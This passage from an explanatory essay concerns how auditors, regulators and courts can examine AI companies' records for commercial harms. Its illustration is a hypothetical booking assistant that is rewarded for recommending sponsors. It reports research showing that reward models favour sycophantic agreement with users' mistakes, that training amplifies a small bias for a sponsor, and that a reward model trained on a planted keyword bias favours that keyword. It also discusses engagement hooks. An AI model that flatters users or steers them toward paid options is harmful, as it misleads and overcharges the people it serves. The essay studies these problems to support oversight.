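In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured a similar gap in public reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

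The researchers then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on questions with a positive gap and less often on the others.

Their mathematics also shows how a small gap can have a large effect. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the company trains towards high rewards. If naming a sponsor adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward of an otherwise identical answer, then

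odds of naming the sponsor after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Suppose the booking assistant recommends the sponsor 10% of the time before training, and naming the sponsor adds 0.5 to the reward. Training raises that rate to 23% if β = 2 and to 45% if β = 4. The auditor therefore needs the training settings as well as the reward gap.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test that could be adapted to check whether a reward model favours a sponsor's name. Researchers trained a reward model on preferences biased towards answers containing the keyword "AI", then used it to score pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word. The answer with "AI" won 76.9% of the time, compared with 12.9% to 30.3% of the time under four reward models from outside the experiment.

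Those outside models show that an auditor can't assume an unbiased reward model would choose each name half the time. If the sponsor's name wins 70% of pairs in the booking company's reward model, the auditor should check how often it wins in other companies' reward models, and how often similar airlines that paid nothing win in the booking company's model.

A flattery gap is weak evidence of intent because it can arise unintentionally. Shapira and colleagues trace it to raters, who may favour an agreeable answer because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models for how often they abandoned a correct answer once the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from 12% to 87% across models and question sets. A gap in favour of one airline that appears only after the airline signs a contract is much harder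 to explain as unintended.

Auditors also need a way to find preferences they did not think to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for the scores a reward model has given to answers, then tests those reasons on altered answers. It produced six candidate biases from 50 pairs. An auditor could use this method to look for a preference for engagement hooks, such as ending an answer with an invitation to keep talking.

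All of these experiments used reward models that researchers could run themselves. The large AI companies keep theirs private, but a company could, without handing over the weights, let an auditor submit pairs and receive scores. The auditor would have to test every reward signal, since a model of raters' preferences would not include a separate reward for revenue.

### Checking records without full disclosure

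The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work on the company's premises or computers and take away only their conclusions. They can then search messages, question staff and request any document they see cited in another. But they have to trust that the company has shown them the real files, and the public has to trust the auditors.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, can reveal whether a record has been altered, because in practice any change to the file produces a different string. On launch day, the booking company could give a regulator the hashes of its reward settings, rater instructions and test results. If a dispute arose two years later, the company could not pass off edited versions as the originals. Hashing costs almost nothing, but it can't show that a record was accurate when the company made it, or rule out a second, more candid memo.

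A more ambitious kind of proof shows which model produced an answer. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a company commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. With the prototype, FlashProve, the auditor needs only a proof for each response and a small file that commits the company to the model, not the model's weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. One high-end graphics processor handles about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much computation as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

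Proving every answer a popular chatbot gives would take far too much computation, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample. If a company had used a different model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer it could not prove. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one processor about 47 minutes. The company would have to keep the information needed to build proofs later, and the auditor would have to choose the answers after the company had given them.

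FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers have formally proved properties of the protocol, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. Even a flawless proof wouldn't show why the company trained the model as it did.

Proofs about training data are much further from practical use. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues described in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Llama 4 Maverick is 40,000 times larger, and its training took many steps. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that takes less computation. The developer hands over its data, code and saved checkpoints, and the auditor repeats parts of the training to see whether the results match. Because the auditor has to see the data, this method can make on-site inspection more reliable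 but can't replace it.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what a company may voluntarily let outsiders see. METR examined how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research, rather than harm to users, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

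METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Under their agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

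The access was still valuable, because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. One private indicator implied 1.97. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An auditor of commercial harms would similarly want to compare a company's public denial that it optimises for engagement with its internal launch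 reviews.

The terms would work less well for an investigation of intent. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety midway through the investigation. If the booking company could do the same, it might cooperate until somebody asked for the revenue weight. It could also redact the one memo that showed it had expected customers to overpay. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

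A company that has the right to block or redact a review may not use that right. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the same risk report, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. But a company accused of profiting from its users has a stronger reason to use such rights, so an agreement for that kind of audit should list the permitted grounds for redaction and let someone outside the company settle disputes.

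Developers are voluntarily giving outside evaluators more access. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and noted that signatories of a White House accord had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of this requires a company to share its advertising contracts or records of its engagement experiments.

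### Who can demand the records?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a written record of purpose. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their main design choices, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". Some open models are exempt, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and further information, have independent experts evaluate a model, and request access that may include source code.

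The Commission can use these powers to check compliance with the rules for general-purpose models or to investigate large-scale risks. The code of practice for the most capable models lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks, but the term there refers mainly to attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that millions of people use for political advice could fit that description more easily than an assistant that sells overpriced flights.

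The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems has applied since February 2025, and fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National regulators enforce the ban. The European Commission can also supervise a product if the same company built both the product and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

Since 29 October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let independent researchers apply through a national regulator for non-public data from very large platforms and search engines, to study risks to society. The detailed rules list A/B test results among the data they may request. The law covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025. Even a designated service may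 not cooperate. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after launch. The answers could contain much of the evidence in the table of records, but the public may wait a long time for it. The commission ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. The law also forbids the commission to publish trade secrets.

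People who sue can obtain documents through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material. They usually need a plausible case first. Results from tests of the model's outputs, such as a matched-pair or farewell test, won't prove intent, but they may persuade a judge to let the case proceed to discovery. Companies can still withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

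An employee may know about a record that nobody outside would think to request, but many of the new protections for AI whistleblowers concern catastrophes. A California law in force since January 2026, for example, protects staff who handle critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An engineer who reported a hidden reward for sponsored sales would have to rely on the state's older protection for employees who report suspected lawbreaking. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, including breaches of its ban on manipulation, since August 2026.

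### Does anyone have to prove intent?

Few of these laws require proof that a company meant to harm its users.

| Law | Is proof of intent necessary? |
|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | No, but significant harm must have occurred or be reasonably likely |
| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Not for a breach, but a fine requires intent or negligence |
| Digital Services Act | Not for access to data or for a breach, but a fine requires intent or negligence |
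| Federal Trade Commission Act | Not for deception or unfairness, but some penalties require knowledge |
| Negligence lawsuits | No |
| Fraud lawsuits | Usually yes |

The table simplifies the Act's ban on manipulation, which covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that have the objective or effect of seriously distorting people's decisions. Despite the word "purposefully", the Act's introduction states that nobody need have intended the significant harm, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulation in training without any human wanting it to.

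The harm requirement will often be a bigger obstacle than intent. Paying $52.50 too much for a flight may not count as significant harm to one customer, even if the company collects millions of dollars this way. The Act also covers harms that build up over time, but that fits a companion app that isolates someone over months better than it fits a single bad purchase.

American consumer law may fit the booking assistant better. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Hiding a commission could meet that test even if the assistant's designers had given no thought to disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

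Records of intent are still worth pursuing when liability depends on effects. They can increase the penalty, since regulators setting a fine for manipulation under the AI Act have to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. They can also reveal an effect that outsiders failed to measure. For example, a company's A/B test results may show that a change made teenagers stay up later, which is evidence of the harm and of the company's knowledge of it.

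### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to open their records to everyone. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. In a post that Brinsa quotes, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

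This argument is stronger for METR's question than for an audit of commercial harms. A rival could learn a lot from how Anthropic speeds up its research, but much less from the fact that a booking assistant is rewarded for sponsored sales or that removing the reward halves those sales. An auditor could publish both facts without describing the model's architecture or training data. Disclosure to the authorities need not be public. American law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

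Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the argument applies at least as well to commercial harms, where a company might be willing to pay for a lenient audit.

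An auditor holding several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Such attacks are a better reason to have auditors examine weights and contracts on the company's own machines than to refuse the examination.

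User privacy is mainly a concern when an auditor requests conversations. Reward weights, contracts and launch decisions contain few personal details, and the company can report A/B test results as totals. If an auditor needs conversations, the company can remove names and restrict who sees them. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed and under confidentiality rules. What people tell a chatbot can still sometimes identify them, so an auditor should ask for conversations only when the other records are not enough to answer a question.

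Disclosure may also discourage honest record-keeping. If any internal warning can end up in court, managers may tell staff to raise concerns by phone. Auditors can partly counter this by asking for the same set of documents for every launch. If a company has tester comments for nine launches and none for the tenth, the auditor can interview the staff who worked on the tenth.
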